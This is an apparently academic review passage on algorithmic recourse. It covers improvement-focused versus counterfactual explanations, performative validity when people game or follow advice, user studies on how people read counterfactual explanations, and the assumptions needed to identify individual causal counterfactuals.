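A person puts effort a₁ into the cause and a₂ into the effect, with a fixed limit on a₁² + a₂². If the model's score is simply the effect, the score rises by αa₁ + a₂, and the split that raises it most is a₁/a₂ = α. With α = 10, people put ten times as much effort into the cause as into the effect and achieve 99.5% of the greatest possible improvement, even though the model doesn't use the cause as an input. With α = 0.1, they achieve about 10%.

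An effect of the outcome can be a good incentive when it is hard to fake. Applicants cannot easily change a professor's letter directly, so the best way to get a better one may be to do better research. A cough is the opposite case, because treating it with cough drops is much easier than avoiding the infection.

### Requiring a changed outcome

König and colleagues proposed a method that looks for the cheapest action likely to produce a favourable outcome, written Y = 1. It differs from the earlier methods mainly in its constraint:

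| Method | What it searches for | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | Nearest feature values x′ | The model approves x′ |
| Causal recourse | Cheapest action | The model approves the features that result from the action |
| Improvement-focused recourse | Cheapest action | The probability that Y = 1 after the action is at least a chosen level |

The probability in the last row is called γ, the *improvement confidence*. Computing it with a full causal model takes the usual three steps of abduction, action and prediction. Visitors are screened because nobody knows whether they are currently infected, so the abduction step infers the background factors twice, once assuming the visitor is infected and once assuming they are healthy. It then weights the two results by how likely each assumption is, given the visitor's features.

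For an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms, the probability of infection is about 99.5%. In the example's equations, anyone who is unvaccinated and infected would have been healthy if vaccinated. Vaccination therefore has a γ of about 99.5%. Cough drops have a γ of 0.5%, which is just the chance that the visitor was healthy all along. (A vaccine does not cure an existing infection, so the advice makes sense only for a later visit.)

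The method does not require the model to approve the person afterwards. König and colleagues argue that this requirement would be redundant if improvement already led to approval. If it did not, the requirement would rule out some easy ways to improve only because the model fails to detect them, and they would rather fix the model. They acknowledge that this is partly a moral position. An applicant who needs the loan might reasonably insist on both improvement and approval.

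### From improvement to acceptance

A high improvement confidence guarantees a high chance of acceptance if the model's scores are right on average for people who take the action. For example, if the action gives them a 95% chance of a good outcome, their scores must average 0.95.

Let the model accept scores above a threshold t, and let η be the probability that a person who takes the action is accepted. An accepted person's score is at most 1, and a rejected person's score is at most t. The average score, which equals γ, therefore cannot be more than

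η × 1 + (1 − η) × t

Rearranging this gives

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and a threshold of t = 0.5, the chance of acceptance is at least 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. With γ = 0.75 it is at least 0.5, and if γ is no higher than the threshold there is no guarantee. The chance is higher than these minimums unless every accepted person has a score of 1 and every rejected person has a score exactly at the threshold.

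The condition is plausible when the action changes a cause. If there is no hidden confounding, changing a cause does not change the relation between the features and the outcome, so what the model learned from old records still applies, provided the new feature values fall within the range of those records. Acting on an effect does change the relation, which is why cough drops made the hospital's predictions wrong.

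The condition can fail even for actions on causes when γ comes from an individual calculation. That calculation uses the person's old record, which may reveal something about their background factors, but the lender's model receives only the new record. König and colleagues suggest assessing people who reapply with a second model that also takes the old record and the action as inputs. In their experiments, however, the ordinary model accepted these people about as reliably as the second model did.

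### Tests with simulated people

König and colleagues compared the three methods on four datasets, with 10 runs of 200 people each. They used simulated people because nobody can observe what would have happened if a real person had acted differently. Two of the datasets are abstract, with three features each. In the third, a degree and work experience affect programming skill, which in turn affects activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The fourth is a more detailed version of the Covid example. The table shows the share of people who had a favourable outcome after following the advice. The second and third methods had a target confidence of 95%.

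| Dataset | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes | 41% | 49% | 95% |
| Three features, one an effect | 17% | 23% | 96% |
| Programming skill | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Covid | 0% | 0% | 95% |

The original model accepted at least 95% of people in every cell of this table, so the first two methods did what they were designed to do. On the skill data, these methods only recommended improving the GitHub profile, for example by adding more commits (saved changes to code). An employer that hired applicants for following this advice would hire people who were still unqualified.

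The zeros depend on assumptions about effort. In the skill data, one unit of work experience takes as much effort as 50,000 commits, so any method that optimizes only the prediction will recommend commits. The 95% figures need similar caution because every method received the correct causal model. The third method's figures mainly confirm that it reaches its target when that model is right.

The first row is more surprising. Gaming is impossible there, yet fewer than half of the people improved under the first two methods. This is because the easiest way to get accepted is to stop as soon as the score reaches 0.5, where a good outcome is about as likely as a bad one. Even advice restricted to causes must therefore aim well beyond the threshold to make improvement likely.

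This margin probably also explains much of what König and colleagues found when they trained further models on the same kind of data, with similar accuracy, and checked whether these would accept the same people. On the first three datasets, acceptance fell to between 60% and 76% for the first two methods but stayed at 98% or more for the third. The gap was just as large where every feature was a cause, so gaming cannot be the whole explanation. On the Covid data, the first two methods did slightly better than the third.

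### When many people follow the same advice

Models also change because people follow the advice. König and colleagues retrained the hospital's model on 2,000 original records and 2,000 records of people who had followed the advice to remove their symptoms. Having no symptoms was now much weaker evidence of health, and the new model turned away everyone who was unvaccinated. Taking cough drops then got people in only if they were already vaccinated, as about 13% of those the hospital had originally turned away were.

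In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study this effect in general. They call advice *performatively valid* if the best possible model trained on data that include people who followed the advice also accepts those of them whom the original model would now accept. They prove that advice is valid if knowing what advice someone followed would not help to predict their outcome once their new features are known. Advice to take cough drops does not meet this condition, because a visitor without symptoms who has just taken cough drops is far more likely to be infected than one who has not.

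If there is no hidden confounding, advice can become invalid in only two ways. One is by telling people to change an effect of the outcome. For example, a psychiatric hospital uses a model to decide whether a patient may spend a day outside, based on a general risk assessment and a short questionnaire about the patient's mood that day. If patients learn which answers to give, the questionnaire becomes less informative and the retrained model relies more on the general assessment. Patients with a poor assessment who had only just qualified by changing their answers are then refused again.

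The other way is harder to notice, because the advice itself can be about a genuine cause. It arises when the model or the method of advice uses an effect to decide who should do what. König and colleagues show this with a company that hires programmers:

- Half of the applicants have a degree. All of these are active on GitHub, and 55% of them are qualified.
- The other half have no degree. Of these, 45% are qualified, and exactly those 45% are active on GitHub.

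The company accepts anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 0.5, which means everyone who is active on GitHub. It rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and advises them to get a degree.

Whether a person is qualified also depends on an unmeasured trait that König and colleagues call autonomy, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People without a degree need more than 0.55 to be qualified, and people with one need more than 0.45. The rejected applicants all have 0.55 or less. If they get a degree, only those between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified, which is 0.10/0.55, or about 18% of them. In this example everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, so the rejected applicants who get one have the same records as the original graduates.

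Now suppose the company retrains its model on data in which 20% of the records come from these returning applicants. The original applicants make up the other 80%, and half of them, 40% of the total, have both a degree and GitHub activity. The share of qualified people among everyone with both features is now

(0.4 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.18) / (0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 0.43

This is below 0.5, so the new model rejects them all. König and colleagues give 0.48 because their calculation treats all the original applicants as having both features, but the conclusion is the same. By the corrected calculation, a share of just over 7% would be enough to change the decision. The original graduates are rejected too, although they are as well qualified as before.

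The example is a weaker objection to improvement-focused advice than it seems. An estimate for this applicant would account for their lack of GitHub activity and give them only an 18% chance of being qualified with a degree. If the target were 50% or more, the method would not recommend the degree. It would do so only if the estimate came from a broader group, such as everyone who might get a degree, for whom the chance is 55%.

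König and colleagues also give two conditions under which advice to act on causes stays valid. The first is that the relevant background factors are drawn afresh before the next decision, as a patient's daily mood might be, so the old record contains no information about the new outcome. The second is that the background factors stay the same, but the old and new records contain the same information about them. This is true of many simple equations, including those in which background factors are only added or multiplied. The hiring example meets neither condition, because GitHub activity indicates a person's autonomy only while they have no degree.

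They then tested the methods in five simulated settings and one based on real data about college students. In the college test, a model predicts whether a student's first-year grades will be above the median, using two features that the causal graph treats as a cause and an effect of the grades. They retrained the model on data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed the methods' advice. After retraining, the acceptance rate for people who had followed the advice fell by 81 percentage points for counterfactual explanations and by 79 to 81 for causal recourse, but did not fall for improvement-focused recourse.

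Results were similar in four of the five simulated settings, where acceptance fell by 85 to 98 points for the first two methods. In the fifth, it fell by only 1 to 16 points. Acceptance held steady for the third method in all five.

König and colleagues made the effect easier to act on than the causes, to bring out the differences between the methods. The results therefore show how much can go wrong when people act on effects, but not how often advice would lead them to do so. They also estimated the effects of acting from a linear causal model fitted to the data, without observing any students who followed advice. Their causal graph is questionable too, because it treats a feature known at admission as an effect of first-year grades, which come later. The feature more plausibly shares a cause with the grades.

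A lender may retrain its model many times, and Avasarala and colleagues call the resulting advice a moving goalpost. Their example of gaming is opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. They prove that if people's responses to the model are weak enough, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, meaning that retraining it on the behaviour it produces gives the same model again. In their experiments with credit data, accounting for how actions affect both the features and repayment produced models that gave people less reason to game.

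Institutions can also check for cheating. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) describes a game in which some institutions explain their refusals and try to detect manipulation by people who reapply. In that game, doing both can lead applicants to improve rather than cheat.

When places are limited, applicants can truly improve and still be rejected. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, considers decisions such as university admissions, where an institution accepts a fixed share of applicants. Suppose a university takes the best 100 of 1,000 applicants, and 50 of those rejected then raise their scores above the old cut-off. Now 150 people are above it for 100 places, so the cut-off has to rise, even though the scoring model hasn't changed.

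The acceptance bound assumes a fixed threshold t, so it weakens when competition raises t. With γ = 0.95, a rise in t from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the guaranteed chance of acceptance from 90% to 75%. Jabbari proposes deciding for the whole population who should receive advice and what score they should aim for. In experiments, setting a personal target for each applicant could produce higher acceptance rates among those who were first rejected, but it required more effort from them. A single target for everyone often balanced acceptance and effort better when the aim was a low or medium acceptance rate. Any such gain means that other applicants lose places, because the number of places stays the same.

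### Objections to requiring improvement

Improvement can take much more effort than gaming. On the skill data, improvement-focused advice at 95% confidence took 11.2 units of effort on average, about a hundred times the 0.11 units for causal recourse. On the Covid data, it took between three and four times as much effort as causal recourse. But on the three-feature data with one effect, improvement at 75% confidence took slightly less effort than following a counterfactual explanation.

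König and colleagues (2022) argue that a company which guarantees acceptance to people who game its model commits itself to wrong decisions. If it gives no guarantee, people may spend effort following advice that will not get them accepted by a later model. This argument is strong from the company's point of view, but weaker for an applicant who needs a job now and can reapply next week, before anyone retrains the model. A borrower, however, who games the model to get a loan they cannot repay may end up worse off than if the lender had refused.

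Recommending actions that improve the real outcome does not prevent people from gaming the model. König and colleagues accept that people who want to contest a decision need explanations that reflect what the model uses, and those explanations can also show people how to game it. If a hospital tells visitors that it refused them entry because of their symptoms, they can infer that hiding a cough with cough drops may get them in.

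The word "gaming" can also be unfair to the person. In the Covid example, 5% of the visitors with symptoms are healthy. They have nothing to improve, and by taking cough drops they correct the model's mistake. A qualified job applicant who adds the keywords that a hiring model favours could be doing the same. König and colleagues say that gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task. Miller and colleagues note that people usually judge what counts as gaming from the point of view of whoever runs the system. They cite other researchers' argument that influencing a decision rule can be a legitimate way to control it, whether or not the outcome changes.

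The value of an improvement depends on which outcome is measured. Infection and repayment are fairly definite outcomes, but being a good software engineer is not, and König and colleagues list vaguely defined outcomes among the open problems for their method. In the 2025 paper's hiring example, the model learns from records of whom the company invited to interviews, so the recorded outcome is an invitation, which may differ from skill. If recruiters favoured graduates of certain universities, attending one of them would cause invitations. An improvement-focused method with a correct causal model could then recommend with high confidence that an applicant attend one, even if the degree taught the applicant nothing about programming.

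## What people infer from a counterfactual explanation

Someone who takes cough drops to get past a hospital's screening model probably knows this changes only the prediction. A more worrying possibility is that people mistake an explanation of a prediction for a claim about what causes the outcome.

We have reason to expect this mistake, because people often use counterfactuals to judge causes. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, give the example of a runner who sprains an ankle, takes a painkiller that causes fatigue, and loses a race. People blame the painkiller more if they know of an alternative without that side effect than if the alternative would also have made her tired.

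### Advice for a friend who wants a higher salary

Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people to imagine that a friend called Tom wanted to earn more and had asked for their advice. The questions covered nine features. An advanced degree and the sector Tom works in could plausibly affect his pay. An office plant and a smart watch seem irrelevant. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a penthouse flat are more likely to be effects of a high salary. The other two features were hours of sleep and frequent skiing trips.

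A control group of 30 people heard nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system used these features and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 also got a counterfactual explanation for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Everyone then answered two main questions about each feature, on a scale from 0 to 100. One was whether they would expect people with that feature to earn more, which is about association. The other was whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to raise his salary, which depends on what an intervention would do.

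| Groups compared | Expecting the feature to predict salary | Recommending that Tom act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only, against control | different (p = .03) | no significant difference (p = .74) |
| Explanation, against prediction only | no significant difference (p = .36) | higher with the explanation (p < .001) |
| Explanation, against control | different (p = .002) | higher with the explanation (p < .001) |

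The explanations made people more willing to recommend action, but did not clearly make the features seem better predictors. The increase in willingness came from the seven less plausible features. For the degree and the sector, the groups did not differ significantly, perhaps because people already recommended them strongly.

Each explanation was explicitly about what the AI system would have predicted, but the question was about Tom's real salary, which he could not raise by changing a prediction. So people were not simply helping Tom to game the system, and a lender probably needs to do more than replace "you would have got the loan" with "our model would have approved you".

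The evidence has some weaknesses. Tešić and Hahn inferred people's causal beliefs from their recommendations and never asked directly whether a feature causes higher pay. Some participants may have recommended the office plant because they assumed the researchers wanted them to use the explanation. The p-value of .36 doesn't show that beliefs about prediction stayed the same, especially with only about 30 people in each group. The effect was small (η² = .03, so group membership accounted for about 3% of the variation), and Tešić and Hahn describe the experiment as underpowered. The experiment also covered only one familiar subject, and the advice was hypothetical.

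Their second experiment, with 271 people, partly addresses the worry about sample size. Among participants who saw no warning, the explanations again increased recommendations but did not significantly change how well people thought the features predicted salary.

### Warnings about correlation

The second experiment also tested a remedy. Half of the participants read a note that AI systems learn correlations, and that a feature correlated with higher salary need not cause it. Those who received explanations also read that the explanations were about these correlations. The note appeared on a separate page and again before the questions.

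The note lowered the recommendations of people who had received explanations (p = .01), to about the level of those who had seen only the prediction. It did not significantly change how well people thought the features predicted salary, which is right, because a correlation is still useful for prediction. But recommendations fell for almost all nine features, so the note may also have made people less willing to recommend real causes. It did not identify which features were causes, so people had little basis for lowering their recommendations only for the others.

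In *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems*, Law, Lo and colleagues (2020) found a similar side effect. They studied software that answers questions such as why Mississippi has a high poverty rate by finding a correlated fact and suggesting it as a cause. Some answers were reasonable, such as low employment leading to poverty, while others were not, such as low obesity leading to high house prices. In a study of 200 people, a warning that correlation is not causation seemed to make participants less inclined to confuse the two, but also made them more cautious about the reasonable answers. A second study of 200 people, which included only reasonable answers, did not find these effects.

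Law and colleagues also found that people disagreed less with unreasonable claims shown beside a scatterplot, although a scatterplot shows only a correlation. A lender that adds charts to its explanations might therefore make this mistake more likely.

Experts may need the warning less. In *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022), specialists looked at plots that explained predictions about cases such as a patient's treatment. Several with a background in machine learning pointed out that the plots showed correlations, and one refused to do some of the decision tasks for that reason. This expert thought that youth probably helped patients recover, but based that on medical common sense rather than the plot.

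### "If" and "because"

Other experiments compare counterfactual explanations with explanations that use the word "because". Psychologists call these causal explanations, but the name is misleading here, since no causal model is involved.

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, showed 127 people the decisions of a simulated app that estimates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One group read explanations such as "if John had drunk 3 units instead of 4, he would have been under the limit". Another read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a third saw only the decision. All three groups tried to predict the app's decisions, first with feedback and then without.

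| | Counterfactual | "Because" | Decision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction score | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust score | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

People predicted the app's decisions significantly better with counterfactuals than with no explanation, but not significantly better than with "because" sentences. They still found the counterfactuals much more satisfying and trustworthy than the "because" sentences. Warren and colleagues worry that an explanation can make people feel better about a system without teaching them much about it. The comparison slightly favored the counterfactual, though, since it gave a second value, 3 units, which helps to locate the limit, while the "because" sentence only repeated a number that people could already see.

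Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, matched counterfactual and causal explanations more closely, with phrases such as "if she had drunk more units" and "because she drank few units". They ran four experiments on the alcohol app and on an invented app that rates the safety of chemicals. They report 731 participants in total, although the four samples they analysed add up to 720.

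In the first experiment, people again rated counterfactuals as more helpful but predicted the app's decisions no better. In the second, people imagined that each new case was their own and decided whether they would be prepared to drive, or to handle the chemical. Those who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app more often overall, doing better on safe cases but worse on unsafe ones.

Celar and Byrne think explanations work best when they mention the bad outcome. A counterfactual mentions it when the real outcome was good ("she would have been over the limit if ..."), and a "because" sentence mentions it when the real outcome was bad. If this also applies to loans, counterfactuals would work less well than "because" sentences for refused applicants, since they would describe approval rather than refusal.

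A simpler interpretation, however, is that reading counterfactuals made people more willing to act in general and only slightly better at telling when it was safe. Judging by the confidence intervals, people who had read them were about 15 percentage points more likely to go ahead when it was safe, but also about 8 points more likely to go ahead when it was not.

Neither set of experiments can show whether people see causes where there are none. The alcohol app uses a standard formula based on real causes of blood alcohol, so anyone who took its explanations as causal claims was right. The last two of Celar and Byrne's experiments come closer to testing this, because they reversed the apps' decisions and explanations. For example, the alcohol app might indicate that drinking *less* would have put someone over the limit. People rated these reversed explanations as much less helpful for alcohol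 than for chemicals, where they had no knowledge to check the explanations against.

This gives some support to Tešić and Hahn's expectation that the effect they found would be at least as large in unfamiliar areas. But even for chemicals, people's answers matched the reversed rule only 52% to 53% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

### Following the advice

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) came closer to testing what people do with an explanation. Participants acted as career counsellors for simulated students whose internship applications a model had rejected. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star in one skill. Participants chose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters. They earned a bonus if the student was accepted.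 The bonus was larger if the courses took less time, because the students were struggling to pay their rent. The model did not use the timetable or the students' urgency.

In the first experiment, participants sometimes saw a counterfactual, which was a set of star ratings that would have been enough, and sometimes saw *reason codes*, a ranked list of the three most important skills, similar to the principal reasons that American lenders give. Later experiments compared reason codes with bars showing how much each skill counted, and with two counterfactuals side by side. Each analysis included about 100 people.

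| Experiment | Explanation | Students accepted | Average semesters when the timetable conflicted with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.90 |
| 1 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.47 |
| 2 | Bars | 81.0% | 2.62 |
| 2 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.95 |
| 3 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.36 |

The last column covers timetables on which the suggested courses would take three semesters, although another successful plan would take only two. On these timetables, roughly nine in ten successful plans took three semesters with one counterfactual, compared with about half with reason codes. When the timetable suited the counterfactual, the counterfactual led to slightly faster plans than reason codes did (2.00 semesters against 2.08).

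Most people followed the suggestion closely and did not find the faster plan. This was not a failure of causal reasoning, because each course raised only one skill. The features were therefore independent, and taking the suggested courses guaranteed acceptance. If real applicants follow suggestions as closely, they will also follow explanations that ignore downstream effects. Even so, 74% of participants preferred the counterfactual to the reason codes, which is another case of people liking an explanation more than it helped them.

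Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that researchers should look beyond counterfactuals, or at least offer several. Their results show that a single counterfactual can lead people to make worse plans, but not how often it does, because the team designed the timetables to create the conflict. The task also favored reason codes, because the model was a simple weighted sum and so the same skills mattered most for every student. A ranked list of skills would be less reliable if the importance of one skill depended on another.

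No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed people after a real refusal to see whether they acted on a counterfactual explanation, or what happened when they did. Recent work mostly measures preferences and understanding:

- *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) put 41 people through realistic credit scenarios over two days to find out how they choose between explanations. In its pilot study with 20 people, the explanation they preferred was the one favoured by closeness in only 64% of cases.
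- *From Facts to Foils* (2025) asks whether people prefer counterfactual or "because" explanations of what automated homes and offices do.
- *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) has people estimate house prices with an AI model's help, and compares how different counterfactual explanations affect their understanding and their reliance on the model.

### Stating what a reader may conclude

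Besides a short warning about what not to infer, people need to know what they can infer. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) want whoever provides an explanation to state this. They imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000, who learns that she needs a balance of $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year, save the extra money for two years and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that a $14,000 balance will still be enough when she is older and has a higher income, which the explanation does not establish.

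An *explanation card* adds to a counterfactual explanation the range of feature values within which its advice holds. Günther and colleagues made one for a model trained on German credit records. It advises an applicant without savings to save 100 Deutschmarks. A larger sum would also work, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependants might lead to another refusal.

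This would help with a problem from earlier sections, because an applicant who expects a side effect can check whether it matters to the model, though they still have to work out which side effects to expect. The card also doesn't show whether saving would make repayment more likely, and its wording ("because you do not have savings") could encourage the causal reading that Tešić and Hahn found. A lender could add Tešić and Hahn's note about correlation to the card.

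Günther and colleagues call the benefits of the extra information obvious, but the contributions they list, which are the cards, mathematical guarantees and a legal analysis, don't include a test on readers. A test would be worthwhile because extra detail can backfire. In the second internship experiment, the bars gave people more information than reason codes did, but led to slower plans when the timetable got in the way.

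## What an individual causal counterfactual has to assume

An applicant with an explanation card still has to work out what else an action will change. This was easy for the refused loan applicant because the example supplied the savings equation. A raise of $10,000 brings the balance to $28,000 and the lender's sum to exactly $225,000. A real lender has records and perhaps an experiment, but no such equation. To say what a raise would do for this one person, the lender has to make the assumptions in the table, which are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

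| Assumption | What it adds | Can data test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention is well defined | The question has an answer at all | Partly, by comparing different ways of making the same change |
| The causal graph is correct | Shows which features an action can affect | Partly; an experiment can settle the direction of an arrow |
| No hidden confounding | Lets an analyst read differences in the records as average effects | Not with records alone; an experiment can expose confounding |
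| The data cover the changed values | Lets an analyst estimate those effects without extrapolating | Yes, by counting |
| The equations are known, or at least how background factors enter them | An answer for one person instead of an average | Mostly not, even with an experiment |
| Circumstances stay stable | Turns "would have happened" into "will happen" | Yes, with data on the same people before and after they act |

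Beretta remarks that each step up Pearl's ladder of causation needs stronger assumptions, many of which nobody can test directly. The first four assumptions are enough for average effects. The serious difficulties begin with the fifth, and the sixth matters even to someone who knows every equation.

### What data can check

Records can show that some of the assumptions in a causal graph are wrong. A missing arrow usually implies that two features are independent once certain others are held fixed, and an analyst can check the records for that independence. But records alone can't show whether salary affects balance or balance affects salary, while an experiment that randomly assigned raises could.

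Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, distinguish two assumptions of no confounding. The weaker one is that people who chose to act had the same average result as everyone would have had by acting, and likewise for those who did not act. An analyst can test this by comparing experimental data with observational data. The stronger one is that the pair of results each person would get with and without acting is independent of what the person chose. No data can test this, because nobody ever observes both results for the same person. People accept it because they can think of no common cause of the choice and the results.

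The easiest assumption is coverage, which requires that every treatment has some chance of occurring among people of every type (Braun, Daoud and Peña 2026, *Symmetries of Counterfactuals*). In the simulated loan population, only about one in 740 people who earn $75,000 has $30,000 or more in the bank. A lender with a few thousand records would have almost no such people in its data and would be relying on its savings equation instead.

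Whether circumstances stay stable depends on what is being studied. Tian and Pearl think it reasonable to treat the background factors as constant for machines, and for patients whose genes and physique change little between diagnosis and treatment, but less reasonable in economics, where outside shocks keep occurring. A loan applicant's circumstances seem closer to the economic case, especially if a raise takes two years to show up in savings. Plečko and colleagues make a weaker assumption than constancy, requiring only that a person's lasting traits stay the same and that passing ones, such as sleep before an exam, are drawn again from the same distribution. Even this assumption fails if people do better on a test the second time they take it.

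### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Suppose X is 1 for people who have taken a certain course and 0 for everyone else, W is a score, and the lender approves anyone with a score of at least 1. (The course is only an illustration, since Plečko and colleagues give these variables no meaning.) Here are two models of how the score comes about:

Model A: W := X + U

Model B: W := X + (−1)^X · U

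In both, a fair coin decides X, and U follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

For people who have not taken the course, (−1)^0 is 1, so both equations reduce to W = U. For people who have, model A gives 1 + U and model B gives 1 − U. Since U is distributed symmetrically around 0, these two have the same distribution, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The models therefore produce the same distribution of records. Both also predict that if the course were assigned at random, 50% of those who take it would reach a score of 1, compared with 16% of those who don't.

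A refused applicant with X = 0 and W = 0.5 has U = 0.5 under both models. If they take the course, model A gives them a score of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the lender approves them. Model B gives them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the lender refuses them again. More data of the same kind can't settle which model is right, because each person in the experiment is observed only with the course or only without it.

Model B reverses the ranking, so that the people who would have scored worst without the course score best with it. A remedial course might have a milder effect of this kind if it helped weak students and bored strong ones. The model is implausible for most courses, but we know that from experience with courses, not from the scores.

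Sending this applicant on the course and seeing what happens answers the question if U stays the same in the meantime. Plečko and colleagues note that when background factors barely change, the result after acting is in effect the counterfactual. So data on the same people before and after an action can answer the question about an individual, which a randomised experiment can't, but only under the sixth assumption.

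*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* gives a pair of models that disagree more widely. They match in every observation and every experiment. Yet for a certain person, one model implies that a third variable would have been 0 if the first had been different, and the other implies that it would have been K, where K can be any whole number. The error from choosing the wrong model therefore has no upper limit. The paper concludes that without knowing the true equations, nobody can in general guarantee that an action will reverse a decision, whatever the amount and type of data. This limit doesn't apply to actions on features without descendants, which is why the $5,000 deposit was safe.

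### The causal hierarchy theorem

The *causal hierarchy theorem*, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove for models with finitely many variables and values, shows that these pairs are typical. For almost every structural causal model, there is another that agrees with it on all interventional facts but disagrees on some counterfactual one. Likewise, for almost every model, there is another that agrees with it on all observational facts but disagrees on some interventional one. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

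The proof for the upper level is a subtler version of what model B does. It takes two settings of the background factors that lead to different results under some intervention, and swaps those results with a small probability. The averages stay the same, but the swap changes how a person's result with the intervention relates to their result without it. There are exceptions, such as when one variable is an exact copy of another, with no background factors of its own. Experiments then settle every counterfactual about the two.

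The theorem implies only that at least one counterfactual question will go unanswered, which may not be the one an applicant cares about. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against taking it as a general impossibility result, since much of their field looks for modest assumptions under which data from one level can be used to answer questions at the next.

### Features as they were before the action

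Given how hard individual counterfactuals are, it's tempting to make do with an interventional question about people who share the applicant's other features. Plečko and colleagues show with a four-variable example that this can go badly wrong. All the variables are 0 or 1. To make it concrete, suppose they are:

- V₁, enrolling on a course;
- V₂, having a permanent job;
- V₃, holding a certificate, which requires enrolling and also passing (V₃ := V₁ and U₃);
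- V₄, having a bank reference, which everyone with a permanent job has and some others have too (V₄ := V₂ or U₄).

V₁ and V₂ equal U₁ and U₂, and each of the four background factors is a fair coin flip. The lender wants at least three of the four features. An applicant who has none of them plans to enrol and to get a reference, an intervention written as do(V₁ = 1, V₄ = 1).

The interventional version fixes V₁ and V₄ at 1 and then conditions on the applicant's other features, V₂ = 0 and V₃ = 0. Only two of the four features then equal 1, so the probability of approval is 0.

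The individual counterfactual starts from the applicant's record instead. No job means U₂ = 0, and no reference means U₄ = 0. We can't infer U₃ from the missing certificate, because someone who never enrolled would have no certificate whatever the value of U₃. U₃ is therefore still equally likely to be 0 or 1. After the action, the applicant has the course and the reference, and also has the certificate if U₃ = 1. The probability of approval is 1/2.

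The first calculation was wrong because it treated the missing certificate as a fact about the situation *after* enrolling. It gives the figure for people who enrolled but still have no certificate because they failed. The applicant has not failed yet, so the second figure is much closer to what they need, provided circumstances stay stable.

A middle option is to condition only on V₂, which the action does not affect. This also gives 1/2 here because the applicant's old V₃ was uninformative. In the loan example, the two approaches give different answers because the applicant's old balance revealed an extra $2,500 that the average for a given salary leaves out. Methods for incomplete causal knowledge use the middle option, although its answer is cruder.

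### What restores a single answer

The most common extra assumption is *additive noise*, which gives the equation the same form as the savings equation, W := f(X) + U. We can then get f from the records, because the average score is 0 without the course and 1 with it. The applicant is 0.5 above average without the course, so they will be 0.5 above average with it, which matches model A rather than model B. The assumption can be partly tested, because it implies that scores are spread around their average in the same way whatever X is. If the scores of people who took the course were twice as spread out as those of people who didn't, the assumption would be false. But data from model B also pass this test perfectly, so passing it does little to show that the assumption is true.

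Equations are *invertible* if an analyst can use them to recover U exactly from the observed features. Each invertible model gives one counterfactual answer, but invertibility does not determine which model is correct, since Models A and B are both invertible. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (Tan, Chen and Du, 2026) proves the point with a similar pair, in which a person's value after the intervention is either y or −y. The paper studies robots, where such reversals are common because the same small disturbance can push an object one way or the other depending on where the robot touches it. Its remedy allows reversals but requires that any two models that fit the data label the background factors consistently in every situation. That requirement would settle the answer, but it comes very close to assuming the conclusion, and the observed scores cannot confirm it.

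*Monotonicity* is the assumption that a higher U never lowers W, whatever the value of X. It is weaker than additive noise because it lets the course help some people more than others. It is still enough to identify the counterfactual when W is a single continuous number, because everyone keeps their rank. The applicant's score of 0.5 is at the 69th percentile of people without the course, so with the course they would score 1.5, the 69th percentile of people who took it. Model B violates monotonicity because it would move the applicant down to the 31st percentile. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) treats a constant rank as expected of a consistent counterfactual, but grants that whether this is appropriate depends on the context. People may keep their rank on I.Q. tests or in income, but not when a drug cures some patients and poisons others.

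With two or more outcomes, "the same rank" can be defined in different ways, which give different counterfactuals. Braun and colleagues find that data can help to choose a definition if they include a further measurement that carries information about the background factors and affects the outcomes only through those factors.

Their idea also works on models A and B. Suppose everyone took an aptitude test before the course, and the result reflects U but does not itself affect W. After the course, people with high aptitude do better than others in model A and worse in model B. A randomised experiment that recorded aptitude would therefore tell the two models apart, even though data on X and W alone cannot. In a simulation with two outcomes, Braun and colleagues found that without such a measurement, a person's counterfactual could be anywhere. A measurement that divided people into two groups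 left two possible points, and one that divided them into four groups left only one.

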